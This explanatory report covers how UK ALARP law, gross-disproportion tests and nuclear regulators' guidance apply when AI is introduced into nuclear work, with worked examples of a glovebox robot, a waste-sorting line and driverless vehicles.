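The first step is to rule out options whose risk is too high. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors, explains that the regulator's safety principles contain nine numerical targets, each with a Basic Safety Level, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which it is broadly acceptable. ONR generally expects any new activity to meet at least the Basic Safety Levels, and it does not let a cost-benefit analysis justify an intolerable risk. An AI option that would push one group of workers above the level is therefore ruled out, even if it saves money and makes everyone else safer.

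Options that pass must still meet the ALARP duty, which applies to risks of any size. A broadly acceptable risk is not ALARP if a cheap measure would reduce it further. ONR puts the duty as two questions: what more could the dutyholder do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do so? The only good answer to the second is that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

That test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. Under other case law quoted by HSE, cost carries less weight as the risk increases.

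The law does not define how large the disproportion has to be. ONR repeats a suggestion by John Locke, a former head of HSE, who proposed at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for higher ones. With a factor of 3, a measure that prevents £100,000 worth of harm to workers is reasonably practicable if it costs up to £300,000.

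ONR wants dutyholders to start with the safest option and move to a less safe one only if the safer one is not reasonably practicable. Starting with the AI and asking whether it is safe enough reverses this order. The list of options should also include partial measures and combinations, such as using the AI for only some welds.

In its April 2026 report, ONR adds that the comparison should cover the system's whole life. For an AI component, this includes installing it, retesting it after each change and disposing of contaminated equipment. It also includes ordinary workplace hazards, since a robot that lowers radiation doses might still injure a maintenance worker.

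### What savings can and cannot justify

Many proposed uses of AI are expected to save money as well as improve safety. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* allows a dutyholder's own gains from a safety measure to offset its cost, so the net sacrifice is weighed against the reduction in risk. If a robot that makes a task safer costs £1 million and saves £700,000 in labour, the net sacrifice is £300,000. If it saved £1.2 million, there would be no net sacrifice and the dutyholder would struggle to justify not installing the robot, so savings can make a safer option a legal requirement.

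The argument is much harder when the AI is cheaper but less safe. The existing method is then the safety measure, and the cost of keeping it is the saving the operator gives up. ONR puts the benefit of the weld application at around £20 million for a typical new power station, without explaining what the figure includes. Suppose the operator would lose all of this by keeping its radiographers, and the software would slightly increase the risk of an accident that harms the public. With a factor of 10, the saving could justify the change only if the added harm was valued at less than £2 million over the plant's life. If an accident would cost £2 billion in deaths, clean-up and disruption, the software would have to add less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of one over that period.

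Even that argument would probably fail. ONR does not usually accept less protection than relevant good practice provides, and it does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole argument. If good practice is for a radiographer to read every film, the operator cannot justify a worse inspection by pointing to a large saving. The operator would do better to show that the new arrangement finds at least as many serious flaws as the old one, because it would then not need to weigh money against risk.

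Some benefits do not count in the weighing. ONR ignores whether a dutyholder can afford a measure. It also believes it has no legal authority to consider national goals such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". An operator can count profit lost during an outage, but only for the extra outage time the measure causes.

The factor itself is now in dispute. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which reviewed regulation for the government, wants to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. Nail cites a 2011 judgment in which the UK's highest court called the existing test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". His law firm had proposed an almost identical change to the Taskforce. An article in the British Safety Council's *Is workplace health safe in 2026* disagrees,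 and links criticism of ALARP to a wider dislike of precaution among policymakers.

The government accepted all the Taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. It told the UK Parliament that it would clarify how proportionality applies in nuclear work, without reducing protections for workers or the public. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero had already tried to make decisions more proportionate within existing legal duties through its *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* (2025).

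The change could matter a great deal for uses of AI that are cheaper but less safe than the existing method. In the weld example, reducing the factor from 10 to 1 would let the saving justify up to £20 million of added harm instead of £2 million. The change would make no difference to an AI that was both cheaper and safer.

### New functions, better performance and automation

Adelard divides the benefits of AI into new functions, better performance and automation. Each is measured against a different alternative.

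Adelard expects the greatest benefits from new functions, which neither people nor conventional software can practicably perform, such as finding early signs of failure in very large sets of plant data. If nothing else can do the task, there may be no other way to check the result, and the function then depends entirely on the AI. The alternative is to go without the function, which seems an easy standard to beat, but the dutyholder has to distinguish a missing answer from a wrong one. The plant may be no worse off than before if the software misses a sign of failure, but it is worse off if the software wrongly reports that a pump is sound and staff cancel an inspection.

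Some new functions come from doing a task on a different scale. For example, several small autonomous vehicles could replace one large vehicle with a driver, so a single crash would do less damage. Adelard points out that this benefit depends on the vehicles failing independently, which is unlikely if they all run the same model.

Better performance means doing an existing task faster or more accurately. The alternative is a method that already works, and Adelard thinks an AI that is only slightly better on some inputs is unlikely to be justifiable, particularly if it can fail in new ways. However, the operator can help the case by keeping the existing method as a backup. For example, an AI that detects faults earlier than conventional software might run alongside that software, so the plant would be no worse off when the AI misses a fault. False alarms could still cancel the benefit by shutting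 the plant down unnecessarily.

Automation can be worthwhile even if the AI does the task no better than a person, because it can take the person out of danger. The dutyholder has to compare the danger of the original task with the danger of the AI failing and of the work needed to recover. Adelard considers a successful case infeasible if failure or recovery would be far more dangerous than the task. If failure has negligible consequences and recovery is no more dangerous than doing the task without AI, the risk may be ALARP.

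An operator can also have a person do the task and an AI check it. The AI gives its own answer and alerts the person when their answers differ. It gives the same answer to the same input however long the shift has been, so it may catch mistakes people make in monotonous work. Adelard expects the person to keep the final decision. The benefit shrinks if people ignore the alerts or come to rely on them.

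### The robot in the glovebox

The 2023 sandbox pilot considered automation of this kind. ONR and the Environment Agency describe a glovebox in which technicians process highly radioactive material by hand. The participants looked at two ways to use a robot. A person could control its arms remotely while the AI provided force feedback to prevent collisions, or the robot could do the task itself under remote supervision. The main hazards were harm to the operator and a leak, which would also create a large amount of radioactive waste.

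The figures below are illustrative because CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give none for their glovebox example. The figures use the person-millisievert, a unit for the total dose to a group. If ten people each receive 2 millisieverts, their total dose is 20 person-millisieverts.

Suppose the robot saves 20 person-millisieverts a year compared with manual work, and each breach of the containment costs 50. The robot breaks even at:

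20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 extra breaches a year, or one every two and a half years

That is a very easy standard. But manual work may not be the right comparison. If a remotely operated arm without AI would already save 18 person-millisieverts, the AI adds only 2:

2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 extra breaches a year, or one every 25 years

The robot is the same in both calculations. Changing the alternative makes the standard ten times as strict.

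These limits apply to extra breaches because people and remote arms can also damage a glovebox. The table uses an assumed routine dose of 22 person-millisieverts a year for manual work and adds a breach rate for each option.

| Way of working | Routine dose a year | Breaches a year | Average dose from breaches | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 22 | 0.02 | 1 | 23 |
| Remote arm without AI | 4 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
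| AI robot in the same glovebox | 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 7 |
| AI robot in stronger containment | 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A dutyholder who compared the AI robot only with manual work would report that it cut the total dose by 70%, even though the remote arm would have cut it by 80%.

The last row reflects the main engineering change the pilot's participants identified, replacing the glovebox with containment that could withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. They also suggested limiting the arm's force and using conventional equipment to confirm each movement. With these measures, the AI robot becomes the best option in the table. A fair comparison would also put the remote arm in the stronger containment, but its routine dose would keep its total at 4 or more.

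#### What the totals leave out

Recovery work could remove the AI's advantage. If the robot jams four times a year and people receive 0.5 person-millisieverts each time they free it, the extra 2 person-millisieverts a year cancel its benefit over the remote arm. The dutyholder needs to count these interventions during trials, even if none of them involves a breach.

The total also doesn't show how the dose is distributed. Routine work might spread 20 person-millisieverts over ten technicians, while two people repairing the containment after a breach might receive 50 between them. If they shared it equally, each repairer would receive 25 millisieverts, above the UK's usual annual limit of 20 for radiation workers. The robot could therefore reduce the average total and still be unacceptable unless the operator planned the repair differently.

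A rare but much worse event may barely affect the average. The pilot's participants asked whether the robot might start a nuclear chain reaction by changing the form of the material or bringing in something that slows neutrons. A breach with a collective dose of 50 person-millisieverts does not represent that hazard, so the dutyholder would have to analyse it separately and show that something other than the AI prevents a chain reaction.

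#### How much the extra benefit is worth

Suppose each person-sievert causes 0.05 fatal cancers and the dutyholder values preventing a death at £2 million. One person-millisievert is then worth £100. If both machines had the same breach rate, the AI would save 2 person-millisieverts a year more than the remote arm, which is worth £4,000 over 20 years. With a factor of 3, the ALARP duty would require the dutyholder to choose the AI only if it cost at most £12,000 more than the remote arm. The dutyholder could still choose it to save labour, as long as it was at least as safe.

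By the same method, the remote arm's dose reduction of 18 person-millisieverts a year would be worth £36,000 over 20 years, or £108,000 with the factor. A real arm might cost much more, so the calculation alone could seem to justify continuing to work by hand. This is one reason for ONR's rule against using such an analysis to reject relevant good practice. If similar plants already use remote handling, the dutyholder would need a better reason to keep people at the glovebox.

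#### How much evidence the comparison needs

The choice of alternative also changes how much evidence the dutyholder needs. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that breaches happen less than 0.4 times a year takes about 7.5 years without a breach. Showing that they happen less than 0.04 times a year takes about 75 years. Ten robots could collect those 75 years of evidence in 7.5 years, provided they did the same work and their failures were independent.

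The dose from manual work is therefore much better known than the breach rate for a new robot. Technicians wear dosimeters, which measure the dose, but the breach rate is mostly a guess. The participants in 2023 did not think anyone could put a reliability figure on the AI component. Stronger containment helps because engineers can calculate whether a wall will withstand the arm, whatever commands the AI sends.

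### The risk of leaving an old facility alone

An operator can usually stop work on a glovebox while it considers the options, but an old waste silo may go on corroding whether or not anyone works on it. In such cases ONR expects the dutyholder to compare the extra risk of decommissioning with the risk of inaction. ONR may accept a temporary increase in risk if the operator controls it and the work leads to a safer site. It typically rejects arguments for delay that rest only on discounted future costs or on the temporary risk of the work. It expects dutyholders to protect future generations as well as the present one.

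AI could have a large safety benefit by shortening a cleanup project, even if it isn't especially accurate. Suppose a silo starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious leak each year, and the risk falls steadily to zero as workers empty it. Over a 20-year project, the average yearly chance is 1 in 2,000, so the total chance is about 1%. If AI shortens the project to 15 years, the total falls to 0.75%. The faster project would still be safer overall if the AI added less than 0.25 percentage points of risk over those 15 years, or about 1 in 6,000 a year.

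The benefit exists only if the AI's task is what delays the project. If workers can remove only ten items a day, a sorter that handles a hundred will not empty the silo any sooner. The operator must also consider other ways to speed up the work. If a second conventional sorting line would finish the job in 16 years, the total chance of a leak would be 0.8%. The AI could then add only 0.05 percentage points of risk, or about 1 in 30,000 a year, before it became the worse option. As in the glovebox example, a good conventional alternative greatly reduces the risk that the AI can be allowed to add.

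### Driverless cars and what an average can hide

For some uses of AI, measured results could justify relying on it almost completely. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, so if the software misjudges the road, little may be left to prevent a crash. Suppose that over 250 million miles, a company's driverless taxis had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The figures in this example are illustrative.

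This is the right kind of comparison because it measures the actual harm from the complete system against that from the real alternative, so nobody has to prove how the software will respond to every scene. The reduction is large enough that moderate errors in the human baseline probably wouldn't erase it. If the true human rate were half the company's estimate, its taxis would still have 60% fewer injury crashes.

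On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A week later, Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

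An average can also improve greatly while one situation gets worse. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, ten of them in roadworks, and the driverless taxis have 200, with 30 in roadworks. Injury crashes have fallen by 80%, but crashes in roadworks have tripled. Passengers and most other road users are safer, but road workers are in more danger, which the overall rate doesn't show.

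The average also provides less evidence about rarer and more serious harm. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles on the same roads, they would have about 2.5 in 250 million miles. A system that was no safer would have about an 8% chance of having none. A large fall in injuries makes a fall in deaths plausible, but even 250 million miles without a fatal crash would not quite show it with 95% confidence.

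With evidence like this, a regulator could withdraw the taxis' permission only for the type of road where they had failed. A nuclear dutyholder could likewise divide its evidence by type of weld or waste, and claim the benefit only for the types on which the AI has done well. It would also need to record failures that hurt nobody, because they can reveal a dangerous weakness before it shows up in the harm statistics.

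### When a failure would be severe

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC think it would be "very challenging" to justify AI in some applications where failure would have very serious consequences. They add that in some cases conventional technology may be unable to intervene. They accept that better verification methods could change this, but want developers to demonstrate those methods clearly first.

People who want faster adoption reply that refusing AI also has consequences. Technicians keep receiving radiation doses, inspectors keep missing flaws and old silos keep ageing. A regulator may hear about every accident an AI causes, but nobody can easily count the accidents a rejected system would have prevented. The argument is strong where the benefit can be measured. If driverless taxis did have 80% fewer injury crashes, a rule against relying on AI without a human backup would keep them off the road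 and leave more people injured.

Severe accidents, however, are too rare for measured results to show whether the benefits outweigh the risk. Suppose an AI would prevent one worker's death every 1,000 reactor-years, but an uncontained failure would kill 100 people. The deaths prevented would equal the deaths caused at one failure every 100,000 reactor-years. Showing from operation alone, with 95% confidence, that failures are no more frequent than this would take about 300,000 reactor-years without a failure. All the world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000. Car crashes are frequent enough to measure, and each does limited damage while the evidence builds up. Severe reactor accidents are too rare to measure this way and the damage from one is not limited, so the regulators' position is well founded.

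The position is weaker for AI in general. In the glovebox and the silo, the status quo does real harm and engineers can limit the effects of an AI failure, so refusing the AI needs as much justification as accepting it. ONR's guidance already supports this view by treating inaction as a source of risk.

A dutyholder can still bias the comparison by treating the two sides differently. The 2023 pilot's rule that analysts should assume the AI fails helps them find out what else would prevent harm. If they also assumed this when calculating the AI's benefit, they would never find any. The opposite error is to use the AI's average test result and ignore its uncertainty. It is fairer to use best estimates for both options, then repeat the calculation with pessimistic values for each. If the AI is better only under optimistic values, the dutyholder has not shown that it is the safer choice.

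ONR acknowledges that there is often little real-world evidence for comparing AI with alternatives, and many existing methods have never been carefully tested either. Before buying any AI, a dutyholder can start to test its present method by measuring how often it fails. For the glovebox, this would mean recording every torn glove and small leak as well as the technicians' doses.

People who argue from the status quo also tend to assume that those who benefit are the same people who bear the risk. The glovebox technicians benefit from the robot, but a large leak could harm neighbours who gain nothing from it. ONR expects dutyholders to consider workers and the public separately, and the tolerability limits apply to each group. A lower dose for technicians cannot justify an unacceptable risk to someone living nearby. Where both risks are tolerable, the dutyholder can weigh one against the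 other, but it should state how much of the new risk falls on people outside the site and what it could spend to reduce that risk.

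## How should the case change as experience builds up?

Dutyholders know least about an AI component when it first enters service. UK regulators therefore expect them to begin with more protection than the plant may eventually need, and to remove some of it as evidence builds up. But each layer they remove makes the plant more dependent on the AI, so the evidence has to justify relying on the AI and the layers that remain.

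### Starting with strict controls

After the 2023 pilot, ONR and the Environment Agency recommended introducing AI in phases. In the structural integrity application, the AI would first advise inspectors and only later decide which items needed no inspection. Operators would also gain experience with AI on systems with no safety, security or environmental significance. The participants suggested running the AI alongside a fixed model, a simple benchmark or a different AI, but warned that failures might still be hard to recognise. They wanted users to begin in "a spirit of distrust" and to challenge the AI's output.

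In 2026, ONR applied the same idea to the controls around the AI. If the AI's reliability is very uncertain, the operator should start with stringent controls and measure false positives and false negatives during trials or early operation. The operator can then relax controls that prove "unnecessarily onerous". ONR gives the example of a waste-sorting line, where the operator would use the measured error rates to help decide which controls against misconsignment to keep.

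ONR's two conditions are that the system must be able to fail safely while the operator is learning about it, and that the dutyholder may need to design the facility so that it can change later. For example, a sorting line built without room for an inspection bench could not start with a manual check or bring one back later.

Adelard's *Route Map* proposes a similar order for the whole industry, from AI that poses minimal safety risk to AI in safety-critical roles. It suggests that regulators could accept the first low-integrity uses within one to five years and critical ones, such as AI in control rooms, within three to ten. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the industry was still early in the first, preparatory phase. It still listed how to manage the risk from changes to an AI system over time as a research need.

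### What the early record has to show

Suppose an AI component picks LLW out of waste that would otherwise go to the ILW store. It picks 20,000 items a year. A gamma detector scans every picked item, and a person inspects it without seeing the detector's reading. An item that fails either check goes to the ILW store. The dutyholder wants to drop the manual inspection because it is slow and exposes people to radiation.

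The first year's log shows which ILW items the AI wrongly picked and what caught them. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

| What caught the item | ILW items |
|---|---|
| The detector and the person | 70 |
| Only the detector | 27 |
| Only the person | 2 |
| Total | 99 |

The line has no known cases of misconsigned waste, but this is the combined record of the AI, the detector and the person, so it doesn't show what would happen without the person. The number of items the person sent back doesn't show this either, because the detector also caught 70 of those 72 items. The case for keeping the inspection depends on the two items that only the person caught.

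The operator can compile this table only if the detector and the person both examine every picked item. If the person went first and removed the 72 items they caught, the detector would never scan them, and nobody could tell how many it would have missed.

The log also gives a rough estimate of the errors that nobody saw. The person caught 70 of the 97 items that the detector caught, or 72%. If the two items that only the person caught are also 72% of those the detector missed, the detector missed about 2.8 items in all, and about 0.8 got past both. Dropping the inspection would raise misconsignment from about one item a year to about three, even though the official record shows none. The true figures could be higher if the same items are difficult for both the person and the detector.

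The person must also judge independently of the AI. If knowing what the AI picked made the person miss more of its errors, as it did for readers in the breast-screening experiment, the log would make the AI look better than it was. The operator could mix in items the AI left behind, so that the person would not know which ones it had picked.

### Dropping a 100% manual check

The dutyholder must first set a tolerable rate of dangerous errors. Suppose it decides that the line should misconsign no more than one item a year on average, or 1 in 20,000 picked items. This is only a design limit, because each misconsigned item would probably still breach the permit. Without the person, the AI and the detector would misconsign about three items a year, which exceeds the limit. The dutyholder therefore keeps the inspection, slows the detector's scan to make it more sensitive, and starts collecting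 evidence again.

The dutyholder can wait for production to supply the evidence. By the rule of three, it would need 60,000 picked items with no dangerous error that the detector missed. But the person would notice only 72% of such errors, so the dutyholder would need about 83,000 items (60,000 ÷ 0.72) in which the person catches none. That would take just over four years.

Testing the detector directly is faster. If the AI wrongly picks about 100 ILW items a year, the detector can miss no more than 1% of them. Showing this with 95% confidence requires testing 299 ILW items with no misses, which might take a few weeks. The test items must resemble the ones the AI gets wrong, so staff should record every item it wrongly picks and build the test set from similar ones.

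Both approaches assume that the AI will go on making about 100 wrong picks a year. With the improved detector and the inspection both in place, another 100 wrong picks a year would add about 0.3 misconsigned items, compared with one if the inspection were removed. Removing the inspection therefore makes the line three to four times as sensitive to the AI's error rate, so the dutyholder should leave some margin below its limit.

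It can also phase out the inspection. For example, the person might inspect a random fifth of the picked items, plus every item of the types that the AI or the detector handled worst. The random sample would mainly help show whether performance had changed.

Before relaxing the check, the dutyholder should write the conditions for restoring it into the operating instructions. On this line, full inspection might return if:

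- the person finds an ILW item that the detector missed;
- the detector misses a known test item;
- a second measurement confirms 15 or more ILW items among the AI's picks in one month, when the usual number is about eight;
- anyone changes the model, the camera, the detector or the source of the waste;
- staff miss a scheduled sample or detector test.

The limit of 15 is a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. Chance alone would trigger it in about 2% of months if nothing had changed, and a doubling of the AI's error rate would trigger it in about 70% of months.

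The operator can restore the inspection only if it still has the bench and staff who have kept in practice. It should also keep the picked waste on site until the detector passes its next test. If the detector failed, the operator would then have to recheck some containers in a yard instead of searching a disposal site.

### The layers missing at Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found that several layers of protection were missing or not working.

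NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the automated driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, when it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to intervene. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

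| Possible layer | At the time of the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking | Switched off while Uber's system drove | Available while Uber's system drove |
| A second operator in the car | Removed | Restored |
| The remaining operator | Looking at her phone | Monitored for attentiveness in real time |
| Company review of video of the operator | Possible, but rarely done | Real-time monitoring added |

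Uber had removed the second operator less than five months earlier (Fortune, 2019). It had also installed a tablet that made the automation easier to monitor. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made the task less complex, but found that removing the second operator still increased the demands on the remaining one and took away a safeguard. It similarly criticised the decision to switch off Volvo's systems without fully replacing what they did.

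The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and said Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight contributed to the crash. According to Fortune, Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

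A list of the car's safety measures would have included an automatic brake, a trained operator and a camera to supervise her, but none of them was providing effective protection that night. A dutyholder can avoid relying on protections that aren't working by regularly checking that each layer in its case is switched on, staffed and doing its job. These checks matter more as experience builds up, because a long run without accidents can make people complacent and weaken the layer meant to prevent accidents.

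### Changes that can undo an accepted case

The evidence for the sorting line applies to one model, one set of equipment and one mix of waste. If any of these changes, the case can become out of date, even if the model stays the same.

| Change | Example on the sorting line | What the dutyholder should do |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs drift | Dirtier, rustier waste arrives from an older building | Test the AI and the detector on the new waste |
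| Equipment ages or changes | A lamp dims, or a new camera records colours differently | Measure the lighting, and compare the old and new cameras |
| Developers retrain the model | They add images of items it got wrong | Retest the whole model, and test the detector on its new errors |
| A supplier updates the software | A new version arrives with a different model inside | Block the update until the tests are complete |
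| The AI moves to another task | A second line uses the same model | Reassess the whole case |

ONR and the Environment Agency list some changes that are easy to overlook: ageing motors, changes in temperature, and new hardware that rounds numbers differently. An organisation's attitude to defects may also change, so that an output the model learned to treat as acceptable no longer is. Participants in the pilot thought it would be difficult to train an AI to recognise a failed camera or light, and recommended protection that does not use AI. They also noted that some tests normally done at the factory may have to be done on site, in real conditions.

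Developers can make a model less sensitive to drift by training it on a wider range of inputs, but Adelard warns that this may make it less accurate on the usual ones. A model trained narrowly on today's waste might do better at first and then deteriorate faster when the waste changes.

Retraining can also invalidate the evidence for the other layers. Suppose it cuts the AI's wrong picks from 100 to 60 a year, but most of the remaining ones are thick metal items that block their own radiation. If the detector misses 10% of the new model's errors instead of 1%, the line will be less safe even though the AI has improved, because it will misconsign six items a year instead of one.

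A supplier may change a model for its own reasons, and may not want to reveal its training data. ONR says that legal accountability stays with the dutyholder, and that contracts need to support secure and traceable updates. The dutyholder should settle the contract terms before buying the system, because it may have little bargaining power later.

### How much to test again

ONR wants revalidation to be in proportion to the change. The dutyholder should have a method for judging whether a modification affects the system's inputs, the quality of the data, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. Adelard is stricter and expects any change to the training data, the algorithm or the training process to require complete revalidation, because nobody can predict which answers will change. It adds that keeping the case up to date may be feasible only for systems that will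 rarely change, and advises operators to consider this while developing the AI.

Adelard's rule is better for retraining, but ONR's approach makes more sense for changes outside the model. Replacing the screen that displays the AI's results might need only a test of whether staff can still read them correctly. For a new camera, the operator could photograph the same items with both the old and new cameras and compare the AI's answers. If 3,000 representative items produced no differences, the operator could be 95% confident that the new camera changed fewer than about 1 in 1,000 answers. This comparison takes much less work than a full test because nobody needs to know the correct answers.

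### Moving the AI to another task

ONR and the Environment Agency recommend assuming that the existing training data is inadequate when an AI moves to a new operation, unless the dutyholder can show otherwise. ONR expects general lessons from the first use to speed up the second use, but by less where people will depend more on the AI.

Suppose the operator moves the sorting model to a line where most of the waste is LLW and the AI has to pick out ILW. The most dangerous error is then missing an ILW item. The first line's evidence is about ILW items wrongly picked as LLW, and its detector never scanned the items left behind. Years of good results on the first line could therefore leave this error almost untested, even if both lines handled identical objects.

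### Agreeing changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers plan some changes to an AI model before they sell the device. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains what such a plan should contain. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still need a new application.

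A plan has three parts. The last column applies them to the sorting line.

| Part | What it contains | Possible version for the sorting line |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the model once a year on images of items it got wrong |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them | Test on new items, with pass marks fixed beforehand, while full manual inspection continues |
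| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks | Check whether the detector still catches the new model's errors |

The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It also says it is not binding, so manufacturers can use another approach that complies with the law.

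This scheme would fit Adelard's strict view of retraining, because it reduces the number of applications without reducing testing. It also fits the recommendation from the 2023 pilot that operators should lock their algorithms and control any modifications. The pilot's participants thought a model that kept learning in service might conflict with current guidance on the nuclear site licence and environmental permit conditions that cover changes to plant. A locked model that changes only in planned steps would be easier to reconcile with that guidance.

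The FDA's plans cover intended changes to a device, so they would not deal with drift or an unexpected update from a supplier. Removing a manual check changes the system around the AI and may leave the model untouched. A nuclear version of the plans could also cover the removal of a check. Before anyone saw the test results, the dutyholder would set the tolerable error rate, the size of the test and the conditions for restoring the check.
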